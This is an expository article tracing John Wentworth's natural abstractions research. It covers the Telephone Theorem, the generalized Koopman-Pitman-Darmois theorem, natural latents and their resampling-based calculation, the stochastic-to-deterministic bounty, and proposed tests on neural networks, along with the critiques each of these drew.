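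### Messages passed through many layers

In the game of Telephone, people in a line whisper a message from one to the next, and it usually comes out garbled. *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth's 2021 post, applies the game to physical systems. Suppose someone wants to work out a toaster's temperature from the air across the room. Nested Markov blankets surround the toaster. Call the state of the toaster M₀, the air in the innermost layer M₁, and so on outward. Information has to cross the layers in order:

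M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → M₃ → …

The layers can also be moments in time. For a box of gas, Mₙ could be the state of every molecule after *n* seconds.

The argument about what survives has four steps:

1. The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can't rise from one layer to the next, because Mₙ₊₁ learns about M₀ only through Mₙ.
2. Mutual information can't fall below zero.
3. A number that never rises and has a floor must settle toward some limit (provided it starts out finite).
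4. Close to that limit, each further layer loses almost nothing.

Far enough from M₀, then, any remaining information about M₀ passes from layer to layer almost perfectly. The limit may be zero, in which case no information survives.

Perfect transmission is a strong condition. If Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain exactly the same information about M₀, then

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁)

for every pair of states that can occur together. The left side depends only on one layer and the right side only on the next, so the equation has the form

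fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

A deterministic constraint is a quantity that is exactly equal in two parts of a system. The constraint here contains all the information in either layer about M₀. In the party game, the players preserve the length of the original message only if each person whispers a message exactly as long as the one they heard. In the box of gas, the constraints are the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

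Wentworth derived the part about constraints first, while thinking about chaos. He gave up on it because he wanted results for noisy systems, where exact equality seemed useless. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realized that the information must converge to a limit, so noisy systems approach the same condition.

One commenter objected that people often recover lost information, for example by asking a week later about a remark they missed. But the speaker still remembers the remark, so a blanket that separates the past from the future has to include the speaker's memory, which means the information was never lost from that layer.

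### Strings that are never copied exactly

The constraints only need to become exact in the limit, which Wentworth called "the big loophole". He illustrated it with an example in which someone cuts two new strings to match the length of an original string, then throws the original away. Each copy has an independent, normally distributed error with variance σ². The person then copies each of the two strings twice and continues in the same way, so that layer *n* has 2ⁿ strings.

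No string is ever an exact copy of its parent, but the average length of each layer changes less and less. The average of layer 1 includes two independent errors, which add a variance of σ²/2. Layer 2 adds four more errors, whose average has a variance of σ²/4. The total error in the average of layer *n* is

σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ²(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ². However many times the strings are replaced, the average remains as good as one direct measurement of the original.

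The table compares this with a relay in which each string has only one copy. It assumes the original length was uncertain, with variance σ².

| Layer | Error variance, two copies each | Information left | Error variance, one copy each | Information left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50σ² | 0.79 bits | σ² | 0.50 bits |
| 2 | 0.75σ² | 0.61 bits | 2σ² | 0.29 bits |
| 5 | 0.97σ² | 0.51 bits | 5σ² | 0.13 bits |
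| 20 | 1.00σ² | 0.50 bits | 20σ² | 0.04 bits |

Survival depends on how fast the number of copies grows, but the number doesn't have to double at each layer. If layers are shells in ordinary space and each small region copies its inner neighbor, the number of copies grows with the square of the distance, and the total error levels off. On a flat sheet, the number grows only in proportion to the distance, and the total error slowly increases without limit.

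Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit works this way, by averaging independent noise. A single wire whose noise halves at each step is strictly a counterexample, because it would also preserve information, although few physical systems become steadily less noisy.

### Solving equations instead of summing over noise

The Telephone Theorem suggests avoiding the huge sum over the variables in between by searching for functions f and g of two neighboring layers such that f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁).

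For the balls in a box, a program could simulate one short step from each of a thousand random states, then adjust a function until its values before and after the step agree. It would have to exclude constant functions, which always agree. Energy would pass this test, and the program would not need to sum over all possible histories. In a linear-Gaussian system, a constraint is a canonical correlation of exactly 1 between neighboring layers, which standard matrix methods can find. Wentworth acknowledged that such equations are not easy to solve in general, but solving them is far easier than computing the sums. A program can also store just f and g instead of an enormous table of probabilities.

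The shortcut works best for exact laws. In the string example, the averages of layers 10 and 11 have a correlation of about 0.9999. If every later pair of neighboring layers had the same correlation, the information would almost disappear within 100,000 layers. The information survives because the correlation keeps getting closer to 1. A program that examines only two neighboring layers can't tell whether the correlation will stay constant or keep rising, so in a noisy system it also has to calculate how the near-constraints change farther out.

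### How much the Telephone Theorem proves

Leon Lang commented on the post with what he called an "uncharitable summary", in which the theorem makes two claims. The first is that the probabilities P(M₀ | Mₙ) are enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which is true by definition. The second is that these probabilities eventually stop changing much from layer to layer, because information can't keep being lost forever. Lang thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the probabilities with something like temperature or volume, but Lang saw no way to find such quantities in general.

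The criticism is fair about the functions in the theorem. Each fₙ is just P(M₀ | Mₙ), and calculating that directly requires the sums Wentworth was trying to avoid. But the constraint between neighboring layers is still useful, because a program can test a candidate such as energy without calculating these probabilities.

Lang's other objection was that the theorem keeps the prediction target fixed. It describes how well ever more distant layers predict M₀, whereas an abstraction should summarize M₀ for predicting distant things. Part of this gap is easy to close. If M₀ affects one layer only through some summary g(M₀), then it affects all later layers only through g(M₀), because its influence has to pass through that layer. A summary that works at one distance therefore works at all greater distances. But the summary need not be small. In a noisy linear chain, the exact value of M₀ always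 slightly affects the prediction, however distant the target is.

Lawrence Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner published full proofs of both of Wentworth's theorems in 2023 with their review, *Natural Abstractions*. Their version of the Telephone Theorem shows that the functions fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability to a limiting random variable. In an appendix, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, they warn that this convergence doesn't mean the constraints hold more and more often. With the string averages, for example, the probability that two successive averages are exactly equal is zero at every layer, even as the difference between them shrinks.

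A more serious gap is that the theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. It holds even for a chain that passes on everything perfectly, such as a noiseless cable with a million wires. Yet Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect low-dimensional summaries, and had described the claim that most physical systems have them as "basically proven", apart from some details that included the dimension. When the review challenged this, he agreed that he had been overexcited. Intuitions from physics had led him to assume that "deterministic" practically implied "low-dimensional", which he now thought was arguably not true in general. This gap matters for the experiments because the test of abstractability was supposed to measure the size of the summary.

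The theorem also concerns infinite distance, while people use abstractions at ordinary distances. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that a gear's rotation matters to someone nearby but is a detail lost in another galaxy. A reader of the original post had similarly suggested asking how far each piece of information travels, instead of whether it travels forever.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, was harsher. In the comments on *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), he wrote that the theorem proves nothing about finite cases, and that its infinite version is not the limit of any sensible finite statement. That goes slightly too far, because the argument about falling information has a finite version. If a 10-bit message passes through 1,000 layers, at most 100 steps can lose 0.1 bits or more, so at least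 900 steps lose less than that. But losing 0.01 bits at every step would still destroy the whole message, so the finite version guarantees only that there are stretches where little is lost.

The appendix sketches an unpublished result of Wentworth's that applies similar counting to a finite collection of variables. It involves removing the variables one at a time and tracking how much information the rest still give about a target. With enough variables, some removal must lose almost none of that information, and the hope is that interesting abstractions appear at these plateaus. Wentworth told Soares that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations.

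### Small summaries and exponential families

Even with the right constraints, a program needs a compact way to represent how the detailed variables behave given those constraints. Wentworth started from a 1930s theorem about statistical estimation. Anyone estimating the mean and variance of a normal distribution can discard the data and keep only the sample mean and sample variance, however many data points there are. These two numbers form a sufficient statistic, a summary that preserves all the information in the data about the unknown quantities.

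Most distributions don't allow this. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but has much heavier tails, and an exact summary of what a sample reveals about its center has to keep every value. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem says that, for independent draws from one distribution, a summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ)) · Π h(Xᵢ)

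Here Θ stands for the unknown quantities, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The functions in g are the features, and the summary is each feature's total over the data. For the normal distribution, the features are x and x², and f(Θ) consists of μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), Wentworth extended the theorem to variables that are neither independent nor identically distributed, as long as they form a sparse Bayes net. In this version, a few variables need not have the exponential-family form. For example, suppose 99 thermometers have normal errors of equal variance and one, the exception, has Cauchy errors. The sum of the 99 readings, together with the exception's raw reading, is a sufficient statistic of two numbers.

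The proof compares the probability of the data under each possible Θ with its probability under a reference value Θ₀. Taking logarithms turns the product over variables into a sum:

ln [P(X | Θ) / P(X | Θ₀)] = Σ ln [P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ, Θ) / P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ, Θ₀)]

The left side, considered for every Θ at once, contains everything X reveals about Θ. If D numbers are enough to determine the left side, the terms on the right can't all contribute something new. All but a limited number of them must be built from the same D patterns, and the summary adds up how much of each pattern is present.

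If each variable has at most *k* others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than *k*²*D* exceptions. With a three-number summary (*D* = 3) and *k* = 12, that is fewer than 432 variables, less than 1% of a network the size of the one Wentworth used in April 2021. If one variable has most of the network in its Markov blanket, *k*²*D* exceeds the total number of variables and the theorem guarantees nothing.

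Readers of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* found conditions missing from the theorem's statement. The range of possible values must not depend on Θ. Otherwise, a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown maximum would be a counterexample, because the largest draw is a sufficient statistic but the distribution is not an exponential family. The summary must also be a smooth function of the data, because a non-smooth function could pack any number of values into one number by interleaving their digits. Wentworth confirmed that he had assumed smoothness.

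### Exact and approximate summaries

*Sufficient statistic paradox* (Cook, 2020) explains a paradox that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw in the original theorem. Statistics is useful only if it can reduce large amounts of data to a few numbers, but the theorem seems to rule this out unless nature follows special laws that nobody believes in. Wentworth instead took it as evident that the world does have small summaries, and concluded that most abstractions should involve exponential families.

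Diaconis's main resolution of the paradox also weakens Wentworth's inference, because the theorem covers exact summaries and real summaries are approximate. Wentworth anticipated this objection and said his proof is "smooth", so a nearly sufficient summary should imply a distribution that is nearly in the exponential family. He didn't prove this, and the Cauchy distribution suggests that the claim needs a careful definition of "nearly". In a large Cauchy sample, a single number captures almost all the information about the true center, namely the center that makes the data most probable. Yet Cauchy distributions with different centers do not form an exponential family.

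Sparsity also matters. *KPD is a weak obstruction*, a later post on the classical theorem, constructs models of dependent variables that have small summaries but follow power laws. In a simple case, if the probability of a set of velocities depends only on their total energy divided by an unknown scale, the total energy is sufficient for estimating the scale, whatever the shape of the distribution. This doesn't contradict Wentworth's theorem, because these variables generally all depend on one another, but it means that a small summary alone doesn't justify the exponential form.

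Soares considered the generalized theorem a fairly shallow consequence of a very strong assumption. In conversation with Wentworth, he distinguished two things that might be small: Θ, the information that makes distant parts of a system independent of each other, and the summary of what local observations reveal about Θ. The theorem assumes that the summary is small. Soares thought this came close to assuming the conclusion, since the puzzle is why small summaries exist so often. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and said he had repeatedly failed to distinguish the two.

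### The conjectured formula and the program

In his September 2021 update, Wentworth combined the theorems into a guess about the general form of abstractions. He wrote X_L for the low-level variables and X_H for the high-level ones:

P(X_L, X_H) = (1/Z) · exp(T(X_H) · Σ fᵢ(X_L)) · P(X_L | X_H = reference value) · P(X_H)

There would probably also be a limited number of exceptions. In a gas, X_L is the positions and velocities of the molecules, X_H is the temperature, and fᵢ is the energy of molecule *i*. The formula starts from the gas at some reference temperature and adjusts each state's probability according to its total energy. Wentworth expected the features in general to be the deterministic constraints from the Telephone Theorem, as they are in statistical mechanics.

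Such a formula would take far less space than a full table. For the 100 patches of wood with three parents each, the reference distribution and three features made of local terms need about four million numbers, instead of 10¹⁰⁰. Some of the difficulty of calculation would remain, because Z is a sum over every low-level state. Standard sampling methods can avoid computing Z, but they can be very slow for systems with long-range order.

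Wentworth had rough arguments for the formula under extra assumptions, but no general proof. He still hoped it would yield the program he had planned, which would take in a simulation and output abstractions. He called the formula "tantalizingly close" to something he could code and test on reasonably large simulations.

*Maxent and Abstractions*, from May 2022, restates the conjecture in terms of maximum entropy. Under this version, the low-level variables should be as random as the system allows, given the average values of the features. Wentworth offered two partial arguments but said he still lacked a fully satisfying general one. He later thought he had a proof based on redundant information, but found that it was wrong. By the 2023 review, he had told Chan, Lang and Jenner that there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false.

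There is also no public record of a working version of the program. In *The Plan 2022 Update*, Wentworth wrote that he had hoped to have efficient algorithms for simulated environments months earlier. He and Jeffery Andrade had both tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, but the attempts "basically did not work". Wentworth reported better results with a narrower, local calculation inside an image-generating neural network, but had not written up either experiment.

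## From redundant information to natural latents

In February 2022, Wentworth shifted from asking which information travels far to asking which information many parts of a system share. His post *Abstractions as Redundant Information* uses pencils as an example. Someone who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core can learn it from any one of a huge number of pencils, and then predict what is inside the others. A gear's rotation is similarly repeated across all its small patches of metal.

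One practical advantage is that a program can search for repeated information without first choosing two neighborhoods to compare.

### Replacing one variable at a time

Wentworth's procedure starts from a random state of the whole system. It then resamples one variable at a time, discarding its value and drawing a new one from that variable's distribution given all the others. If the final state still contains information about the initial one after many such steps, the other variables must have held that information each time one was resampled.

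In a large collection of human genomes, for example, a redrawn genome matches the others wherever they all agree. Where 10% of them carry a mutation, the new genome has about a 10% chance of carrying it. After many rounds, the sequence that all humans share is intact, but the information about who had which mutation is lost.

Information survives indefinitely only if the copies are perfect. Suppose one variable is a coin flip and another is a record of it. If the record is always right, each variable determines the other, so the original result survives every redraw. But if the record is wrong 10% of the time, the correlation with the original flip is multiplied by 0.64 each time the program redraws both variables, and after ten rounds it is about 0.01.

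Many imperfect copies can preserve information for a long time. Another of the post's examples has *n* measurements of a stick's length, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The program redraws the length given the measurements, then the measurements given the length. Each step adds an error of about σ/√n, so after *t* rounds the average measurement has drifted by about σ√(2t/n). For 10,000 measurements with errors of 1 millimeter, the drift is 0.14 millimeters after 100 rounds and 14 millimeters after a million. The length is strictly conserved only if the number of measurements goes to infinity before the number of rounds does. Wentworth counted it as conserved anyway, because in practice he was looking for information that disappears slowly.

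Statisticians already used this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from distributions that are too complicated to calculate with directly. They want the samples to stop depending on the starting state, and they say the program mixes slowly if this takes too long. Wentworth wanted to know what information about the starting state persists. In a simulated magnet below its critical temperature, for example, the direction of each atom keeps changing, but the majority direction can last longer than anyone could run the program. The majority direction is also a good one-number summary of the magnet.

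Slow mixing doesn't always reveal a good summary, though. For example, a chain could record, after each of 100 fair coin flips, whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. Each variable's neighbors determine its value exactly, so redrawing never changes anything and the program conserves all 100 flips. But distant parts of the chain share no information, so the correct summary is empty. Wentworth listed deterministic computation among the loopholes he still had to close.

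He also sketched a proof that variables far apart in a network become independent once everything the resampling procedure conserves is known. The Telephone Theorem had already led him to a similar conclusion, but with a separate summary for each way of moving outward, while resampling gives one summary for all directions. He thought the hard part was over. He estimated that resampling made calculating abstractions "roughly-tractable", but still too slow for the big models where he expected interesting results, so he had not yet run any tests.

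### The smallest explanation

In December 2022, Wentworth posted *The "Minimal Latents" Approach to Natural Abstractions*, which starts from the models that minds build. These models contain latent variables, which people don't observe directly but which explain what they do observe. One example is the bias of a loaded die, which explains why all the rolls favor the same number. A latent variable mediates between observed variables if those variables are independent once the latent variable is known.

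Usually many latents can make the rolls independent. A record of the position of every atom in the die would do so, but it contains far more information than necessary. A minimal latent is a mediator that can be calculated from any other mediator. Any mind whose latents fully explain the rolls must therefore have at least the information in the minimal one.

This brought the theory much closer to the claim that different minds converge, and the theory no longer needed infinite distances. But it was unworkable as the basis for a program, because checking that a latent is minimal seems to require comparing it with every other possible mediator. In 2023 Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell introduced natural latents, which replace that comparison with two conditions.

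### Mediation and redundancy

For two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is natural if it satisfies both of these:

- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation means that Λ contains everything the two parts have in common. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

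For example, suppose two dealers with separate decks secretly agree on red or black, and each deals a random card of that color. The color is a natural latent because either card reveals it, and once it is known, neither card gives further information about the other. In general, Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent given a deterministic constraint, which here is that the colors match.

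Real systems rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so each condition has an error, measured in bits. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the mutual information that remains between X₁ and X₂ once Λ is known. The redundancy errors are H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the average number of bits still needed to identify Λ after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

A short argument connects the two conditions. Let Λ be any mediator and let Λ′ be any variable that each part determines. Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ therefore determines Λ′. With errors, the result becomes

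H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + the two redundancy errors of Λ′.

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that explains the connection between them. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that it is a function of Bob's without knowing anything else about his model. In the card example, Bob's latent might be the suit of the first card, or even the exact card, but either one determines the color. If both agents use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so they differ only in labeling.

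Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. X₁ and X₂ are each always mediators, so Bob could be using either one as his latent. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's only if it is a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. It is enough to check these two mediators instead of every possible one.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions: the agents must divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and their latents must explain all or nearly all of the connection between the two. It also doesn't determine how to divide a summary into concepts. For the machine described earlier, for example, the pair A + B and A − B is as natural as the pair A and B.

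With more than two parts, redundancy can be strong or weak. In the strong version, Λ can be recovered from any single part, just as the temperature of a bucket of well-mixed water can be measured anywhere in the bucket. In the weak version, Λ can be recovered when any one part is left out, just as a die's bias can be estimated about as well from 999 rolls as from 1,000. The error bounds for the weak version grow with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend combining the rolls into two groups of 500.

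Neither version works well for the many concepts that apply to only some parts of the world. A commenter on one of the later posts suggested classifying latents by which groups of variables determine them. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation instead scores latent variables on how compactly they encode the observed ones. *Condensation* (Harwood, 2026) explains the theory in detail.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

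Someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Given the bias, the two batches of flips are independent, so the bias has no mediation error.

Redundancy holds only approximately. For a nearly fair coin, each batch estimates the probability of heads to within about ±0.016 (one standard deviation). That probability has infinitely many digits, so no finite batch determines it exactly, and the strict redundancy error is infinite. The exact share of heads in all 2,000 flips is no better as a latent, because given that share, the number of heads in one batch determines the number in the other, so the batches are no longer independent.

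Wentworth and Lorell avoid the infinite error by using a coarser latent, the median of the first batch, which records only whether heads or tails came up more often. The second batch determines this median to within 0.058 bits on average, because the two batches' medians differ only when the coin is close to fair. By the inequality above, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

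The median is highly redundant, but it is a poor mediator. By a standard approximation, the two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only about 0.9 of them. A latent that records which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 contains the bias explains more but is harder to recover from one batch:

| Latent | Error in recovering it from one batch | Shared information left unexplained |
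|---|---|---|
| Median of the other batch | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Bias in tenths | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell's July 2024 post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* considers a similar case, with two sets of 1,000 die rolls, and describes each set as determining the bias "to reasonable precision". The table shows that a finer latent explains more of the connection but is less redundant, so the choice of precision matters a good deal.

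A looser redundancy condition lets the latent keep all its digits. It measures only how much one batch adds to what the other reveals about the latent, I(Λ; X₁ | X₂). For the bias, this error is about half a bit, because doubling the data halves the variance. Longer batches don't reduce the error, but they increase the information the batches share, to about 8.9 bits for a million flips each, so the error becomes small by comparison.

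### Normal variables again

In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell returned to the problem of finding a summary without guessing it in advance. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses one round of the 2022 procedure. The program draws a new value for each variable given the original values of all the others, and the full set of new values, X′, is the latent. If a natural latent exists, the redrawn variables keep the information they all share, while fresh noise replaces each variable's private noise.

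The post proves that X′ can't be far worse than the best natural latent. If some latent for three or more variables has a mediation error of ε₁ and a strong redundancy error of ε₂, then both errors of X′ are at most 9ε₁ + 7ε₂. So if either error of X′ is large, no latent can have small errors on both conditions.

The accompanying test used 24 normal variables, each equal to a hidden number θ plus noise. θ has a standard deviation of 1 and the noise 0.5. The program received only the covariance matrix, and the post compares the errors of X′, in bits, with those of θ:

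| Condition | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Strong redundancy | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Weak redundancy | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ did about as well as θ, the number that generated the data, even though it was constructed without using θ. But θ isn't a good natural latent in the strong sense, because one measurement gives 1.16 bits about it and the other 23 add 2.14. The test result is also well within the theorem's limit of about 15 bits. The result for X′ rules out a latent with perfect mediation only if that latent's redundancy error is below 0.3 bits. Grouping the measurements into three sets of eight, as the post recommends in such cases, would reduce θ's strong redundancy error to 0.78 bits.

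X′ is also hard to interpret. It consists of 24 noisy numbers, and a researcher still has to work out that they have θ in common, whereas the 2021 calculation produced lists of weights that someone could inspect.

A later series on Gaussian (normal) natural latents describes the summary more directly. Its opening post, *Introduction*, states that jointly normal variables have no exact natural latent unless some of them exactly determine others. This is because every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal only if both are constant. Any summary of the 2021 network must therefore be approximate.

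The post also finds a minimum error that remains even when two variables are almost perfectly correlated. One can derive its size for a normally distributed latent that treats both variables alike. With perfect mediation, each of the two looser redundancy errors is ½ log₂(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation. As ρ approaches 1, each of these errors approaches half a bit, as with the coin. Allowing some mediation error lowers the total to a minimum of about 0.62 bits, or about 0.21 bits for each of the three errors.

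For groups of normal variables, the calculation starts from the canonical correlations, the scale-free measure that the 2021 count lacked. For a chosen allowance of mediation error, the best latent reduces every strong correlation to the same level, which the post calls a "waterline", and leaves weaker correlations unchanged. The leftover information in all the components must add up to the allowance.

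The example used earlier to show how a cutoff affects the size of a summary had correlations of 0.9, 0.45, 0.225 and so on. Applying the waterline to it gives:

| Allowed mediation error | Numbers in the summary |
|---|---|
| More than 1.41 bits | 0 |
| 0.38 to 1.41 bits | 1 |
| 0.12 to 0.38 bits | 2 |
| 0.04 to 0.12 bits | 3 |

A person still has to choose the allowance, but unlike the 2021 cutoff, it has a clear meaning. It is the amount of shared information the summary may leave out.

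The waterline also applies at ordinary distances. Suppose two independent signals pass through a network, one with a correlation of 0.99 per step and the other 0.9, and the allowance is 0.2 bits. The summary contains two numbers at up to nine steps, one from ten to 70 steps, and none beyond that. *Introduction* accordingly predicts that shared concepts lose whole components one at a time as distance grows, instead of gradually blurring. That prediction is for normally distributed variables, and *Introduction* concedes that the real world isn't even approximately normal.

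### The bounty question

The looser redundancy condition, used for the coin's bias, was the original one from 2023. Wentworth and Lorell call latents that satisfy it stochastic, because they can contain irrelevant noise. In the card example, the color together with an unrelated coin flip is a stochastic natural latent, although neither card reveals the flip. A deterministic natural latent must satisfy the stricter condition, which excludes such noise. In the forum version of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell called an earlier version mediocre, mainly because stochastic latents gave weaker guarantees and required a confusing caveat throughout.

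But stochastic latents are easier to find in data. A program can look for three variables such that any two are nearly independent given the third, and each variable is then an approximate natural latent for the other two. Wentworth had derived the same pattern in 2020 for systems without distributed information. If every stochastic latent had a deterministic counterpart, researchers could run the easier test and still get the stronger guarantee.

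In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that an approximate stochastic natural latent always implies a comparably good deterministic one. A commenter on *$500 Bounty Problem* suggested this might be true because one could keep the useful leading digits of the latent and throw away the more random ones. That August, Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with errors for the deterministic latent at most nine times those for the stochastic one, and closed the bounty.

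The proof was wrong because it began by replacing the latent with a resampled copy and assumed that this would increase the errors only by a bounded factor. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, from January 2026, describes counterexamples in which the increase has no limit. Numerical evidence still suggested that the conjecture was true, and the post includes a guess that an automated theorem prover might settle it within a year or two.

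In August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell published a proof that any two variables with finitely many values have a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other researchers have since reduced the factor to 96 and proved a version for more than two variables. Numerical work suggests that the true factor is about 2.

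The answer to the bounty question is yes, but the proven factor is still too large for most uses. A total stochastic error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic latent with an error below 0.1 bits, which is useful. At the 0.62-bit minimum for nearly identical normal variables, the same factor would allow an error of 60 bits, usually far more information than the variables share. The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to construct the deterministic latent.

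### What a program can check

With enough data, a researcher can now estimate how many bits a proposed summary falls short of each condition by, a measure the 2021 proposal lacked. The researcher could set a maximum error before running an experiment and count anything above it as a failure.

This also changed what Wentworth wanted from a program. In 2021 he had planned one to take in a simulation and produce its abstractions. In the comments on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, a reader asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, a large language model. Wentworth expected people would usually find a candidate inside the model by whatever method worked, then check it against the conditions. He had only recently stopped thinking of direct calculation as the main use of the theory. He now thought it was mostly useful for ruling out better latents, for example when designing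 a toy environment with known natural latents in which to train a system.

Direct calculation is still slow for large systems. Redrawing a single variable in a sparse network is fast, because its new value depends only on its Markov blanket. But strong redundancy usually requires large groups of variables, and a group of 500 yes-or-no variables has about 10¹⁵⁰ possible states. Drawing a new state for the whole group requires the kind of calculation that stopped the project in 2021.

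Checking a candidate can also be hard, especially for mediation, because a researcher has to show that nothing else connects the two groups. For example, two groups of 500 otherwise random coins share one bit if their numbers of heads are always both odd or both even. As in the earlier parity example, a statistical test that examines a few coins at a time would miss this connection. Someone who knew the rules generating the coins could see it immediately. When a reader asked whether the checks should use sampled data or the internal structure of the model, Wentworth called it "a big open question".

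## The missing test on learners and the dispute over it

The simulations of 2020 and 2021 computed summaries but had no learner to compare them with. The third experiment in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* would have involved training learners in environments with known abstractions and looking for those abstractions inside the learners. Wentworth ran a few rough experiments on neural networks in 2022 but described them only briefly, in comments and a year-end update. The experiments used image data for which nobody had computed the abstractions in advance, so they couldn't show whether a learner had found the right ones.

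### What people tried in 2022

In August 2022 Wentworth judged the core theory to be "80% nailed down" and proposed a new version of his abstraction thermometer, a "pragmascope" (from the Greek for "thing"). This program would take a trained network, perhaps along with its training environment, and output the summaries the network uses. He reasoned that a thermometer is useful only because a single number for each object predicts which way heat will flow between any two of them. Similarly, the pragmascope would be useful only if different networks trained in the same environment used overlapping summaries.

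Wentworth didn't yet know what form the output should take, so he suggested starting with a way to translate between two networks. The experimenter would train two networks of different designs on the same data until both fit it perfectly. A small change to the data would then slightly shift each network's best parameter values. In some directions, even a small shift in the parameters raises the error sharply. The experimenter would find a change to the data that shifts the first network's parameters in one of these sensitive directions, then check which direction the same change shifts the second network's parameters. If the two networks have learned the same things, the second should also shift in one of its own sensitive directions.

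Wentworth tried this on a simple classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it didn't work well. A handful of images that the network got wrong, or only barely right, dominated all the effects. The standard loss function for classifiers probably explains this. In the two-class case, an image contributes to the sensitivity in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. One image at 0.6 therefore counts as much as about 240 images at 0.999. A reader suggested reweighting the images, but Wentworth had moved on without spending much time on that.

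A second experiment, on a network that generates images, went better. Wentworth computed the Jacobian of the image with respect to the network's input and took its SVD, much as he had once proposed for simulated solid objects. The SVD gives the main ways the image can change when the input changes slightly, and he used it to translate features between networks trained on the same data. This is probably the experiment he reported as a success in his year-end update, *The Plan* (2022). But he called it rough heuristic testing and said it revealed little about the networks' internals. Two networks that produce the same images will tend to vary them in the same ways, however they work inside, so a match is only weak evidence of convergence.

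Readers proposed two tests closer to the original plan but reported no results for either. One reader suggested training a wide range of learners, including transformers, older network designs and decision trees, on small artificial datasets that an experimenter could describe completely, such as sums of three-digit numbers. Finding the same abstraction in three or four types of learner would be informative. Another reader wanted to train a network to output latent variables directly, by rewarding it for making the parts of its input independent given those variables and penalizing it for keeping extra information. Experimenters could then compare the result with what ordinary networks learn, or with what physicists already know about a system such as a simulated magnet.

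A series of posts from late 2022 looked for evidence in brains instead. *Hebbian Natural Abstractions Introduction* aims to provide empirical evidence from "real intelligent agents", using Hebbian learning, a rule under which the connection between two neurons strengthens when they are active together. *Hebbian Natural Abstractions Mathematical Foundations* derives which circuits the rule produces when many neurons feed into one, and when all the neurons in a layer connect to each other. This derivation is mathematical and doesn't measure a learner. It also doesn't directly produce Wentworth's summaries, because a common version of the rule makes a single receiving neuron compute the main component in PCA, which can favor the noisiest inputs, as in the gear example.

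### What a small test would have looked like

The 2021 network was already suitable for a simple test, because Wentworth could calculate all its covariances exactly. One could train a second network to predict the 129 variables of neighborhood 2 from the 109 variables of neighborhood 1 through a narrow layer of *k* units, then compare those units with the computed summary. With all units linear and *k* = 3, this second network would have only 714 weights.

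The experimenter should check how accurately all the units together predict each number in the summary, and how accurately all the numbers together predict each unit. Comparing individual units with individual numbers could miss a match, because the network might store A + B and A − B instead of A and B.

With linear units, however, the mathematics determines the result in advance. Let A be the weights from X to the narrow layer, B the weights from that layer to the prediction, Σ_X the covariance matrix of X, and C the covariance matrix between X and Y. Without the narrow layer, the best linear predictor would be W = Cᵀ Σ_X⁻¹. The average squared error of the network is then

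(error of W) + ‖(W − BA) · Σ_X^(1/2)‖²

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. Training can reduce only the second term. Since BA has to pass through *k* units, its rank is at most *k*. The Eckart–Young theorem says that the closest matrix of rank *k* to a given matrix comes from keeping its *k* largest singular values and setting the rest to zero. The narrow layer must therefore hold the *k* strongest directions of Cᵀ Σ_X^(−1/2). Gradient descent will normally find them if it runs long enough, because the only local minima of this error are global ones.

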